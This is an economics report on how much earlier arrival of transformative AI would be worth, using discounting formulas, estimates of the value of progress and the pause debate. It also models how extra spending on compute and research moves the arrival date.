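# How much is earlier transformative AI worth, and would markets pay for it? Economic models of spending and arrival dates

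## The arrival date as something money can move

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that raises economic growth well above its historical rate, mainly by doing most of the work that people now do. Many writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a closely related idea. Researchers usually try to predict when either will arrive, but a smaller literature in economics treats the arrival date as an outcome of spending. More spending on chips, electricity and researchers should bring the technology sooner, so someone has to decide how much an earlier date is worth.

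*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. Machines that could do all of that work would presumably earn or save a large part of that sum every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at over $300 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the wage bill. Spending has grown since then but is still far below what such machines could earn or save. If AGI would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, why does the world spend so much less than that on getting it sooner?

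People inside the field take the question seriously. In one simulation from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Potlogea and Ho's essay, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also pressed Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, on a version of the question.

### What counts as arrival

AGI is usually defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effect. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters often translate that into a tenfold acceleration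 of economic growth. Some economists, however, define transformative AI by capability. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked the contributors to a 2025 conference to imagine Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", millions of systems as able as the brightest people in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

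Some definitions separate AGI from transformative AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) counts today's language models as AGI but reserves "transformative" for machines that do every valuable task better than people and so could automate all labour. Forecasting questions that sound nearly the same can also produce very different dates. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but expected full automation of labour only in 2116, 69 years later.

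For anyone paying to move the arrival date, the useful definition is the number of years, *T*, until transformative AI is available for use, because a system that exists only inside a laboratory doesn't yet do anyone's work. Even after it is available, the benefits may take time to appear, since productivity in American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Money that brings a laboratory result forward by a year buys much less than a year of benefits if hospitals and factories don't adopt it much sooner as a result.

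### A date to predict and a date to buy

The median forecast for AGI's arrival on Metaculus, a prediction platform, was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. A government or firm cannot learn from such a forecast how the date would change if it doubled its spending.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives each coming year a probability that the technology arrives, which households cannot change. A household's wealth when it arrives determines its share of the AI labour that follows, so households save to improve their position. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post about this work, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, objected that savings pay for data centres, which bring the technology closer, so high saving might benefit everyone instead of being a competition for shares. The author agreed that the model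 omits this link and thought it might be hard to model realistically.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to model how computing power affects arrival dates. They use a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model, the growth rate of this length is proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for research, so halving growth in computing power halves growth in task length. OpenAI's projections of its own spending imply that computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the arrival of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

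The calendar dates are somewhat outdated, because later METR results ran ahead of the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated. The four-year gap is more interesting, but it depends on the contestable assumption, which they state plainly, that computing power for experiments, rather than research labour, limits progress. If AI systems could improve AI software quickly without more chips, spending on chips would have less effect on the arrival date.

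Money and computing power can also be used to delay the arrival date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, research into stronger systems and research into safety. This division determines the date of every milestone. In one simulated policy, the developer works only on safety for 7.5 months and then resumes its old path, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. Amodei has argued that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work. Someone who wants that delay and someone who wants AGI a year sooner both need to know what a year's change in the arrival date is worth.

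Spending and forecasts also affect each other. Sarma and colleagues treat the investment of the large technology firms as an implicit forecast, and warn that the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest claims about dates. If money moves the date, these forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling as well as biased. A confident forecast helps to raise money, the money buys chips, and the chips bring the forecast closer to being right. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead, about how the expected date changes under different levels of investment.

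### The chain from value to spending and back

The models answer all or part of that question by tracing a chain of causes. People value earlier arrival, so someone pays for it. The money buys research inputs, mainly chips, the power to run them and the work of the people who design the systems. These inputs raise effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, which brings the arrival date closer. Once the technology is in use, the economy grows faster and can afford more AI research. Partial automation can start this feedback well before *T*.

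Few models contain every link. *GATE* (2025), the paper behind the $25 trillion figure, comes close. Its three modules connect AI development to economic outcomes, and growth back to investment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* concentrates on the middle of the chain. In its model, firms divide resources between speed and safety, and giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier.

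When investment is a choice inside the model, the best plan isn't necessarily to spend as much as possible immediately. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), the optimal share of output spent on AI first falls and later rises. Returns to research diminish as ideas become harder to find, which favours spending early, while the gains from automating more and more tasks build up slowly, which favours spending later.

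Economists have studied the timing of inventions since the 1960s, when they began to ask how long a firm should wait before developing a product if waiting lowers the cost but delays the sales.

### Putting a value on a later benefit

The first step in the argument relies on four ideas from economics. Present value is the sum today that would grow into a given later sum at the going rate of return. At 5% a year, $100 due in twenty years has a present value of about $38.

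Discounting converts a later sum into an equivalent earlier one, and there are two reasons to do it. One is impatience, which economists measure with *ρ*, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, a pleasure twenty years away counts for about 82% of the same pleasure now.

The other reason is that people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Utility curvature, *θ*, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if *θ* = 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if *θ* = 2, and the same if *θ* = 0.

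Putting the two reasons together gives the Ramsey rule for discounting dollars:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption before arrival. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and *g* at 2%, the worth of a dollar falls by about 3% for each year of delay. After arrival, consumption grows at a higher rate *G*, and if *G* were 20%, the same formula would give an annual rate of decline of 21%. Very fast growth therefore partly reduces the value of the output it produces, because each further dollar matters less as output grows.

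The last idea, the difference between total and marginal value, bears most directly on the $50 trillion puzzle. Suppose AGI would yield $10 trillion a year forever, starting in twenty years. At a 5% discount rate, that stream is worth about $79 trillion today. Starting it one year earlier adds a single payment, nineteen years away, worth about $4 trillion today. A buyer of earlier arrival should compare the cost of moving the date by a year with that $4 trillion, not with the $79 trillion, which is the value of having AGI at all. The buyer also can't price a ten-year advance by multiplying by ten, because each further year has its own value and usually costs more than the one before.

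On these invented numbers, the puzzle is smaller but remains. Arrival a year earlier would still be worth $4 trillion, more than ten times what the large firms were spending annually in 2025. But that spending would look too low only if spending several times as much would bring arrival forward by a year, and only if whoever supplied the money also received the $4 trillion.

### Who would be paying

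So far, this report has not specified whose valuation of earlier AI it means. Society as a whole, the customers of AI companies and the investors behind those companies would each pay a different amount to have it arrive a year sooner.

To model spending by society as a whole, economists imagine a social planner who chooses spending to maximise everyone's welfare. The planner counts benefits that nobody sells and harms that no company pays for. Real governments are a rough stand-in. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed respondents about a "Manhattan Project for AI", which the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results describes as roughly $120 billion a year of US federal money, raised by a sales tax. Respondents expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth by 2030. With American output near $30 trillion, the programme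 would cost about 0.4% of output a year, so a gain of that size would cover the outlay after about three years if it lasted. No private investor could earn that return, because most of the extra income would go to other people.

Customers will pay only for what they get from using the technology, and only as much as their incomes allow. Investors will pay for their share of the proceeds. The capture share is the fraction of an innovation's total benefit that goes to its developers and investors. If an AI service replaces work that cost a firm $100,000 a year, and competition drives the service's price down to $20,000, the firm keeps $80,000 of the $100,000 it would have been willing to pay. The developer's investors get the $20,000 less running costs. Society's gain depends on what the displaced worker goes on to produce, because a saved wage by itself only moves income from one person to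 another. The $50 trillion wage bill is therefore a poor measure of the social benefit, and it is an even worse measure of profit.

*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentary, claims that many laboratory heads and their investors make this mistake and expect the first company with AGI to capture all white-collar pay, about $30 trillion a year worldwide. Private beliefs are hard to check, but the commentary cites the public share-offering papers of SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. In them, the company estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion.

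Investors have other reasons to hold back. Potlogea and Ho mention doubt about how much work AI can automate, fear of regulation or punitive taxes, and the unknown cost of automating physical tasks. They don't claim to know which matters most, and they accept that their model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

### How much growth is at stake

All three payers need some view of how much AI would add to growth. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports published forecasts from about 0.1% to 30% a year. Near the bottom, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years. The OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for highly exposed countries, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios with total growth of 18% a year. Shenk calls the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek 25-fold, but this compares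 a ten-year total with a yearly rate. With both expressed per year, the gap is about 250-fold.

Most economists expect growth near the low end even if very capable AI arrives. The median economist whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year. If AI had surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. The experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would come. Those effects greatly affect how much it is worth to have AI a year earlier. Arrival a year earlier leaves output in every later year about 1% higher if growth rises from 2.5% to 3.5% on arrival, and about 27% higher if it rises to 30%.

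## What one year's earlier arrival is worth

In a simple economy, impatience and the curvature of utility are enough to convert a gain of 1% or 27% in every later year into a price.

### A formula for the value of a year

Suppose that everyone consumes the same amount. Consumption grows at *g* until transformative AI arrives after *T* years, and at *G* forever afterwards. For each year by which arrival moves closer, people in this economy would give up the following amount today, in years of present consumption:

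*V* = exp(−*aT*) × (*G* − *g*) / (*ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*G*), with *a* = *ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*g*

The formula is this report's own illustration. Its ingredients are textbook ones, but it doesn't come from any of the papers cited here.

The difference *G* − *g* is roughly the proportion by which arrival a year earlier raises consumption at every date after arrival.

The denominator, *ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*G*, is the annual rate at which that gain loses value after arrival. By the Ramsey rule, an extra dollar loses value at *ρ* + *θG* a year. But the gain is a fixed percentage of income, so its dollar amount grows at *G* a year, which offsets part of the loss. If the net rate is 5%, the gain's total value equals 1/0.05 = 20 years of the same gain with no discounting.

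The factor exp(−*aT*) makes the same adjustment for the wait before arrival, when consumption grows at *g* instead of *G*.

The algebra is short. Let present consumption be 1, and let the utility of consuming *c* be *c*^(1−*θ*)/(1 − *θ*). Adding up utility over all years, with each year discounted at *ρ*, gives total welfare:

*W* = [(1 − exp(−*aT*))/*a* + exp(−*aT*)/*b*] / (1 − *θ*), with *b* = *ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*G*

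The term divided by *a* covers the years before arrival, and the term divided by *b* covers the years after it. The derivative of *W* with respect to *T* is −exp(−*aT*)(*G* − *g*)/*b*, which is negative, so later arrival lowers welfare. At present consumption, one more unit of consumption adds one unit of utility, so the expression without its minus sign is in years of present consumption. When *θ* = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the same steps give the same formula.

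As expected, *V* is zero when *G* equals *g*, because arrival then changes nothing. With the numbers below, calculating welfare directly for arrival in year 9 and year 10 gives a difference of 11.6 years of consumption at *θ* = 1 and 0.60 at *θ* = 2. The formula gives 11.5 and 0.59. These values are slightly lower because *V* is the rate at exactly ten years, and that rate rises slightly as arrival gets closer.

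### How much depends on utility curvature

This example uses *ρ* = 2%, *g* = 2%, *T* = 10 and *G* = 30%, the top of the range of growth forecasts that Shenk reports. The table also shows *G* = 3%, which is one percentage point above *g*, the increase that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected from very capable AI.

| *θ* | *V* if *G* = 3% | *V* if *G* = 30% | Limit of *V* as *G* rises |
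|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | no finite value | none |
| 1 | 0.41 | 11.5 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

American households spend roughly $20 trillion a year on consumption, so for the United States alone, the bottom row corresponds to about $2.7 trillion with modest growth and $12 trillion with explosive growth. Changing only *θ*, to 1, raises the explosive-growth figure to about $230 trillion.

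At *θ* = 0, consumption grows at 30% a year but is discounted only for impatience, at 2% a year, so its total value over all future years is infinite. This means that a model like this one can't combine *θ* = 0 with 30% growth forever, not that people should pay any price for earlier AI.

At *θ* = 1, the value of arriving a year earlier is proportional to the extra growth, so 28 times as much extra growth makes it worth 28 times as much. At *θ* = 2, the same increase makes it worth only about 4.4 times as much. The yearly gain is still 28 times as large, but it counts for the equivalent of about 3 years instead of 20, because people get rich so quickly that further gains soon hardly matter to them. Economists' large disagreement about growth therefore matters a great deal if *θ* is close to 1, but much less if it is 2.

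Impatience matters in a similar way. Halving *ρ* from 2% to 1% raises the 11.5 years to about 25. At *θ* = 2, even removing impatience raises the figure only from 0.59 to 0.76.

### Why the value has a ceiling

For *θ* above 1, *V* cannot exceed 1/(*θ* − 1) years of present consumption, however fast the economy grows, because utility has an upper limit. When *θ* = 2, for example, utility is −1/*c*. Increasing consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility from −1 to −0.5, and increasing it to 100 raises utility to −0.01, but no amount of consumption raises utility above zero.

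Suppose AI made everyone enormously rich on the day it arrived. Bringing arrival forward by a year would replace one ordinary year with a year of abundance. At today's level of consumption, this would raise utility for that year from −1 to almost 0, a gain of almost one unit. A year's consumption is also worth one unit, if we value it at the rate for a small amount of extra consumption today. So a year of unlimited wealth is worth one year of ordinary consumption. The limit in the table is lower, at 0.67, because the year being replaced is ten years away, when people will already be somewhat richer.

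The same property appears in research on whether AI's benefits could justify its dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that accelerating growth is worth much less when *θ* is above 1, as in its preferred calibration, because even extremely high consumption then yields only finite utility. This conclusion is built into the choice of utility function, but logarithmic utility (*θ* = 1) also builds in an assumption, that going from one million to two million times today's consumption is as good as doubling consumption now. There is no direct evidence for either assumption because nobody has lived at such levels of wealth.

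### Why nobody could pay 11.5 years of consumption

*V* is the marginal rate at which people would trade consumption for slightly earlier arrival. At *θ* = 1, they would give up about 11.5 days of consumption for arrival one day earlier. That is about 3% of a year's consumption, which a country could give up. It could not give up 11.5 years of consumption in one year for arrival a full year earlier, because it produces only about one year's consumption in that time.

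The marginal rate overstates what people would pay for a full year's advance, because giving up consumption hurts more as people give up more of it. With *θ* = 2, multiplying the marginal rate by one year suggests a payment of 59% of a year's consumption. If the whole payment had to come out of this year's consumption, people would give up at most about 38% of it.

With *θ* = 1, they would in principle give up about three quarters of their consumption in each of the nine years before arrival. This answer is hard to take seriously, partly because the model doesn't include a minimum level of consumption that people need to survive. The world as a whole also couldn't avoid the sacrifice by borrowing from its rich future, since chips and power stations have to come out of what people produce now. A high *V* means that the first small gains in time are well worth buying if they cost little, but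 it doesn't determine how much to spend in total.

### A shift in date and a lasting rise in growth

AI might raise growth permanently, but if it would have arrived anyway, someone who pays to bring it forward by a year gets only the value of having it a year sooner.

The philosopher Toby Ord formalizes this distinction in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He uses "advancement" for a change that moves the whole future path earlier by a fixed amount of time, and "speed-up" for one that makes progress faster from then on, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. Speed-ups can be worth far more because the lead keeps growing. But Ord warns that if a speed-up would have happened eventually anyway, making it happen now is only an advancement. His example is agriculture, which people developed independently in at least five parts of the world.

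The formula for *V* gives the value of changing the date when growth speeds up. With *G* = 30%, if AI arrives a year earlier, the economy is afterwards about eleven months ahead of where it would have been. The lead is less than a full year because fast growth starts from a slightly poorer economy. With *G* = 3%, the lead is only four months.

In the same model, getting AI in ten years instead of never is worth *V*/*a*, or about 570 years of present consumption at *θ* = 1 and 15 years at *θ* = 2. Getting it one year earlier is worth 2% of that total at *θ* = 1 and 4% at *θ* = 2.

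Even the value of the shift depends on growth much later. At *θ* = 1, half of the 11.5 years comes from gains more than 35 years after arrival, when consumption would be over 30,000 times its level at arrival. If growth instead stays at 30% for 20 years and then returns to 2%, an earlier arrival makes the boom both start and end a year earlier, and afterwards people are as rich as they would have been anyway. The value of arriving a year earlier then falls from 11.5 years to 3.8 at *θ* = 1. At *θ* = 2, it stays at 0.59, because nearly all of the value came from the first few years.

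Ord reaches a related result without assuming any impatience. If humanity lasts until a fixed date, he finds that a one-year advancement is worth the difference in value between a year at the end of history and a year now. The length of history does not by itself affect the result. Ord also thinks that moving all progress forward by a year would be very hard, perhaps requiring effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive. He expects realistic opportunities to advance it by days.

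### What a little ordinary progress is worth

Other economists have estimated the dollar value of changes in ordinary economic progress. These estimates rest on firmer data than guesses about 30% growth. Matt Clancy of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, asked in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026) what it would be worth if American income per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year, then returned to 2%.

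His rough calculation starts from American output of about $90,000 per person. An extra 0.1% is $90. Later growth builds on the slightly higher level, so people stay $90 a year ahead. The average American is about 40 and collects the $90 for 25 years if they retire at 65. Across 340 million people, the total is $765 billion.

Clancy then adds health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. If technology drives that rise, 5% faster progress for a year adds another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each life. At $282,000 per year of life, the bottom of the US health department's range, the gain is worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in total. Income and health together come to about $1.2 trillion.

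Some of these shortcuts raise the total and others lower it. Clancy doesn't discount the $90 payments, and discounting them at 5% would reduce the income part to about $430 billion. He also leaves out people not yet born and doesn't let the $90 grow with incomes, and changing either would raise the total. The health part is especially sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. At $1.5 million, the top of the health department's range, the health part alone would be about $2.6 trillion.

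Clancy also built a fuller model that accounts for discounting, population and future generations. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), it simulates the economy for 300 years with and without the faster progress, and measures the gain as the cash payment today that would leave people equally well off. On its default settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion. This is some reassurance about the rough version, though both assume that a brief burst of progress leaves people ahead permanently.

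Clancy's burst is what Ord calls an advancement. An extra 0.1% on a path that grows by 2% a year puts the economy about 18 days ahead, so, in proportion, a full year would be worth roughly $25 trillion, or about 80% of annual American output. The income part alone would be worth half a year's output, because income would be 2% higher for 25 years. With logarithmic utility and impatience of 2%, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 2.1% would be worth 50 times as much as a rise that lasts one year.

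### A year without research

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) imagine that a country stops all research for one year. It then carries out the same projects in the same order, so the economy reaches every later level of productivity one year late. By comparing output with and without the pause, they can value research without tracing how each invention helps or harms other firms, because total output already includes those effects. The calculation also accounts for failed projects, because research spending includes their cost.

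The halt saves a year of research spending, a share *x*/*y* of national income, and makes people poorer by one year's growth from then on. Jones and Summers write the ratio of benefit to cost as:

(*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*)

They take American growth of 1.8%, research spending of 2.7% of income and a discount rate, *r*, of 5%. The benefit is then 0.018/0.05, or 36% of a year's income. Dividing this by research spending gives a ratio of 13.3, so on these numbers a dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits on average.

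The 36% figure understates the loss from the halt, because the same percentage of income amounts to more dollars as income grows. Accounting for this raises the loss to about 56% of a year's income. The formula for *V* gives the same figure if growth is zero during the halt and 1.8% after it. The saving from postponing research spending rises in the same proportion, because that spending also grows with the economy, so the ratio remains 13.3.

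The ratio of benefits to costs falls to 4.9 if research takes 20 years to pay off. It falls to between 4.0 and 5.3 if new ideas are useful only once firms have built them into new machines, because the machines are then part of the cost. This second correction matters for AI, whose improvements depend on huge purchases of chips and buildings. Other corrections raise the ratio. Official statistics tend to miss improvements in product quality, and counting longer lives brings the ratio to between 15.8 and 31.9. Jones and Summers consider about $5 of benefit per dollar a conservative estimate.

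These are all average returns on the research the country already does, and a planner deciding whether to spend more needs the return on the next dollar. Jones and Summers show that the two are equal if growth rises in proportion to research effort. But they also cite evidence that keeping growth constant has required more and more researchers. If extra effort has diminishing returns, the next dollar earns less than the average one. They still expect it to earn a lot, partly because investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, so unfunded projects may not be much worse than funded ones.

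### What the formula leaves out

*V* counts only consumption, so it leaves out deaths that earlier medical advances would prevent. Health makes up nearly 40% of the total in Clancy's estimate. If AI speeds up medicine as much as it speeds up everything else, the formula could miss a benefit about as large as the one it includes.

It also assumes that everyone has the same income. A 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one at *θ* = 1, but at *θ* = 2 it is worth only a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times as much. If most of the early gains go to well-off people who own shares in AI companies, *V* is too high. If cheap medical advice and tutoring reach poor countries quickly, it may be too low. Clancy says that his trillion dollars is the value of broadly shared progress. A Coefficient Giving analysis found that the returns to research are high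 but typically lower than the returns from giving cash to people in absolute poverty, which shows how much the recipient matters.

Slow adoption also reduces *V*. If growth picks up only 20 years after AI becomes available, *V* falls from 0.59 to 0.26 years of consumption at *θ* = 2 and *G* = 30%. A 20-year delay is around the lower end of the range for electricity in American factories. Even the lower value assumes that if AI arrives a year earlier, it is also adopted a year earlier, which may not happen.

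People may also care about things that consumption doesn't measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that a social objective based only on consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life after AGI good. For example, many people value their work for more than the wages, but under the formula, a world that has lost such work counts as better off by exactly the rise in its consumption.

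### The argument against a pause

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has used Clancy's estimate to argue against pausing AI development. He reasons that if one year of slightly faster growth is worth a trillion dollars, a pause would lose an enormous amount over time, poverty would stay higher than necessary, and people would die waiting for delayed medical advances. He accepts that some form of pause might sometimes be worth considering, but thinks delaying technology should require strong evidence.

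Delay does have a cost, which people who discuss pauses often don't quantify. By the formula above, with *θ* = 2, a pause that delayed arrival by a year would cost between 0.13 and 0.59 years of consumption, or trillions of dollars for the United States alone.

The usual reply is that neither Clancy's calculation nor the formula for *V* includes any harm from going faster, which is what people who want a pause hope to prevent. A pause that costs $12 trillion is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that we can't even be sure whether the value of faster progress is positive or negative, because it might also bring forward the end of humanity. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad, only that the usual case for advancing it leaves this question out.

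This reply seems correct to me as far as the arithmetic goes, and Krier's demand for strong evidence doesn't answer it.

 A high standard of evidence for delay already assumes that going ahead is the safe default, which is the point in dispute.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. To apply Clancy's figure to a pause, we need to know how much growth the pause would remove. Guthmann (2026) put this question to the Effective Altruism Forum in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* and wrote that he hadn't seen a great analysis of it. He imagined a pause in training frontier models while people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. A good part of the next few years' gains might come from that work. If so, a year without frontier training would delay the benefits by less than a year.

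## How much time extra spending buys

Getting transformative AI a year earlier may be worth trillions of dollars, but whether anyone should pay for it depends on the price. Doubling a developer's budget rarely halves the time it needs, and once the developer has used the easiest ways to save time, each further month saved costs more than the last.

### Why doubling the budget does not halve the time

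Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes three ways to speed up a research project, which he first worked out while studying weapons development. A manager can assign more people to it, start later steps before all the results of earlier ones are in, or try several approaches at once. All three waste some effort or resources. Each added person contributes less than the one before. A laboratory that starts a large training run before its small experiments have finished may tie up its chips on an inferior design. If several teams work on the same problem in parallel, most of their work may turn out to be unnecessary.

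The cost of parallel attempts is easy to calculate. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagines ten approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one of them works is 89%. If each takes a year and costs $1 million, and the team stops as soon as something works, his formulas give these averages:

| Schedule | Expected time | Expected cost |
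|---|---|---|
| One approach at a time | 4.5 years | $4.5 million |
| Two batches of five | 1.3 years | $6.6 million |
| All ten at once | 1 year | $10 million |

Trying the approaches in batches of five instead of one at a time saves about three years, at roughly $0.7 million per year saved. Trying all ten at once saves only four more months, at about $10 million per year saved. The team then pays for every approach, including those that an early success would have made unnecessary.

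Scherer finds the same pattern when the approaches differ in cost or in their chances of success. If the team learns from failed attempts, working in sequence looks even better, because a team making ten attempts at once can't use the results of one to plan the others.

Speeding up a project generally costs more, except when the project is so slow that the added months of paying for staff and buildings outweigh the savings. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. The economist Richard Nelson gave an example in which building two prototype aircraft at once took 51 months and cost $88 million, while building one took 58 months and cost $90 million. Scherer replied that a developer could instead build a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does. This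 approach costs $80 million on average and takes 66 months, so building two at once saves 15 months but costs $8 million more.

A project is worth speeding up until finishing one period sooner would cost as much as an extra period of benefits is worth. Very valuable projects therefore justify a lot of duplicated effort. American authorities initially backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost $100 million, and took four of them into production.

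Evidence from ordinary industry is harder to get, because firms don't run the same project twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues studied the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971). They examined what determines the percentage by which cost rises when a firm cuts the time by 1%, and compared how long the projects took with the durations that would have maximised expected profit. That comparison relies on managers' estimates, so its accuracy depends on their guesses about schedules they never tried.

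Experienced AI researchers are also scarce, and offering higher salaries often just draws them away from rivals. Data centres and their power supply take time to build, however much money is available. *GATE* includes this difficulty as an adjustment cost, which makes rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion.

### A formula for the date

Gan's model, built to study how developers might pace their work, contains a formula that converts a change in research effort into a change in date. Research advances at this speed:

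d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *F* is an index of capability. It is 0 when AI fully automates software engineering and 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *t* is the time since *F* was 0. Gan counts in months, but years work equally well.
- *K* is the developer's computing power. It starts at *K*₀ and grows at a constant rate *κ*, the input growth rate. (Gan writes this rate as *G*, which here already stands for growth after arrival.)
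- *x* is the share of computing power that goes into research on stronger systems, and *x*₀ is its usual value.
- *ε* is the returns exponent. If it is 0.5, four times as much research computing power doubles the speed of research.
- *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of research when the best available model has capability *F*. It can rise as models begin to help with the work.

Dividing both sides by *φ*(*F*) and adding up from the start gives:

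*Φ*(*F*) = (*xK*₀)^*ε* × (exp(*γt*) − 1)/*γ*, with *γ* = *εκ*

Here *Φ*(*F*), the integral of 1/*φ* from 0 to *F*, is the total research effort it takes to reach capability *F*. It is the same whatever share the developer chooses. If the milestone arrives at *t*₀ with the usual share and at *t*ₓ with a different one, then:

exp(*γt*ₓ) − 1 = *M* × (exp(*γt*₀) − 1), with *M* = (*x*₀/*x*)^*ε*

Gan applies this to a period of 18 months, but the algebra also fits a longer wait. Suppose *κ* is 1 a year, so inputs multiply by about 2.7 each year, and *ε* is 0.5. Then *γ* is 0.5, and doubling the research share gives *M* = 1/√2, or 0.707. For a milestone ten years away, exp(5) − 1 is 147.4. Multiplying by 0.707 gives 104.2, and solving for the new arrival time gives 9.31 years, so the doubling brings the milestone forward by a little over eight months. For a milestone one year away, the same steps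 give 0.755 years, or about three months sooner.

For distant dates, the two 1s in the formula hardly matter, and without them it simplifies to:

*t*₀ − *t*ₓ ≈ ln 2/*κ*

The inputs double every ln 2/*κ* years anyway. A developer that doubles its research computing power today therefore has, at every later date, the computing power it would otherwise have had ln 2/*κ* years later, and it ends up that far ahead. Doubling brings a near arrival date forward by less because the lead takes time to build up.

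The returns exponent has dropped out because it affects a doubling of computing power and ordinary growth in computing power equally. If research responds only weakly to computing power, both achieve less, so the doubling still saves the same amount of time.

The table shows what a lasting doubling buys for a milestone ten years away, with *ε* at 0.5.

| *κ* | Yearly growth of inputs | Time bought | ln 2/*κ* |
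|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.9 years | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.25 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.69 years | 0.69 years |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 0.46 years | 0.46 years |

The faster inputs already grow, the less time doubling them saves. For the same reason, a developer that accepts a delay can devote a much smaller share of its computing power to research. In Gan's main scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original research path exactly with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it instead cuts the research share from 50% to 7.7% for the whole period, an 18-month path takes 30 months.

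The eight-month figure in the worked example also assumes that the developer keeps its research share doubled until the milestone arrives. If it doubles the share for the first year only, the ten-year date moves by little more than a day, because the first year contributes a tiny part of the total effort. Doubling it only from year nine onwards moves the date by about 89 days but takes more than 5,000 times as much extra computing power, so the early doubling has a much larger effect per unit of computing used.

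The formula is simple partly because its only input is computing power, with no separate role for people. A developer that already uses half its computing power for research can double that share only once. To expand its research computing further, it would need more chips.

### How fast the inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent measurements of these inputs. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The global stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the total staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

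At these rates, training computing power doubles in five or six months, chips in seven, and staff in eight to twelve. So if a developer could permanently double everything it puts into research, a distant arrival date would come forward by only five months to a year. Data on training runs after 2024 are scarce, and headcount includes people who do no research, but even large errors in these figures would leave the gain well short of several years.

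Better algorithms multiply what the chips can do. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so if it triples, a third of the computing power is enough. Published estimates of its growth differ widely:

- 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training, in small models
- 2.5-fold for the same stage at the largest scale
- threefold for that stage in another study
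- between 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process

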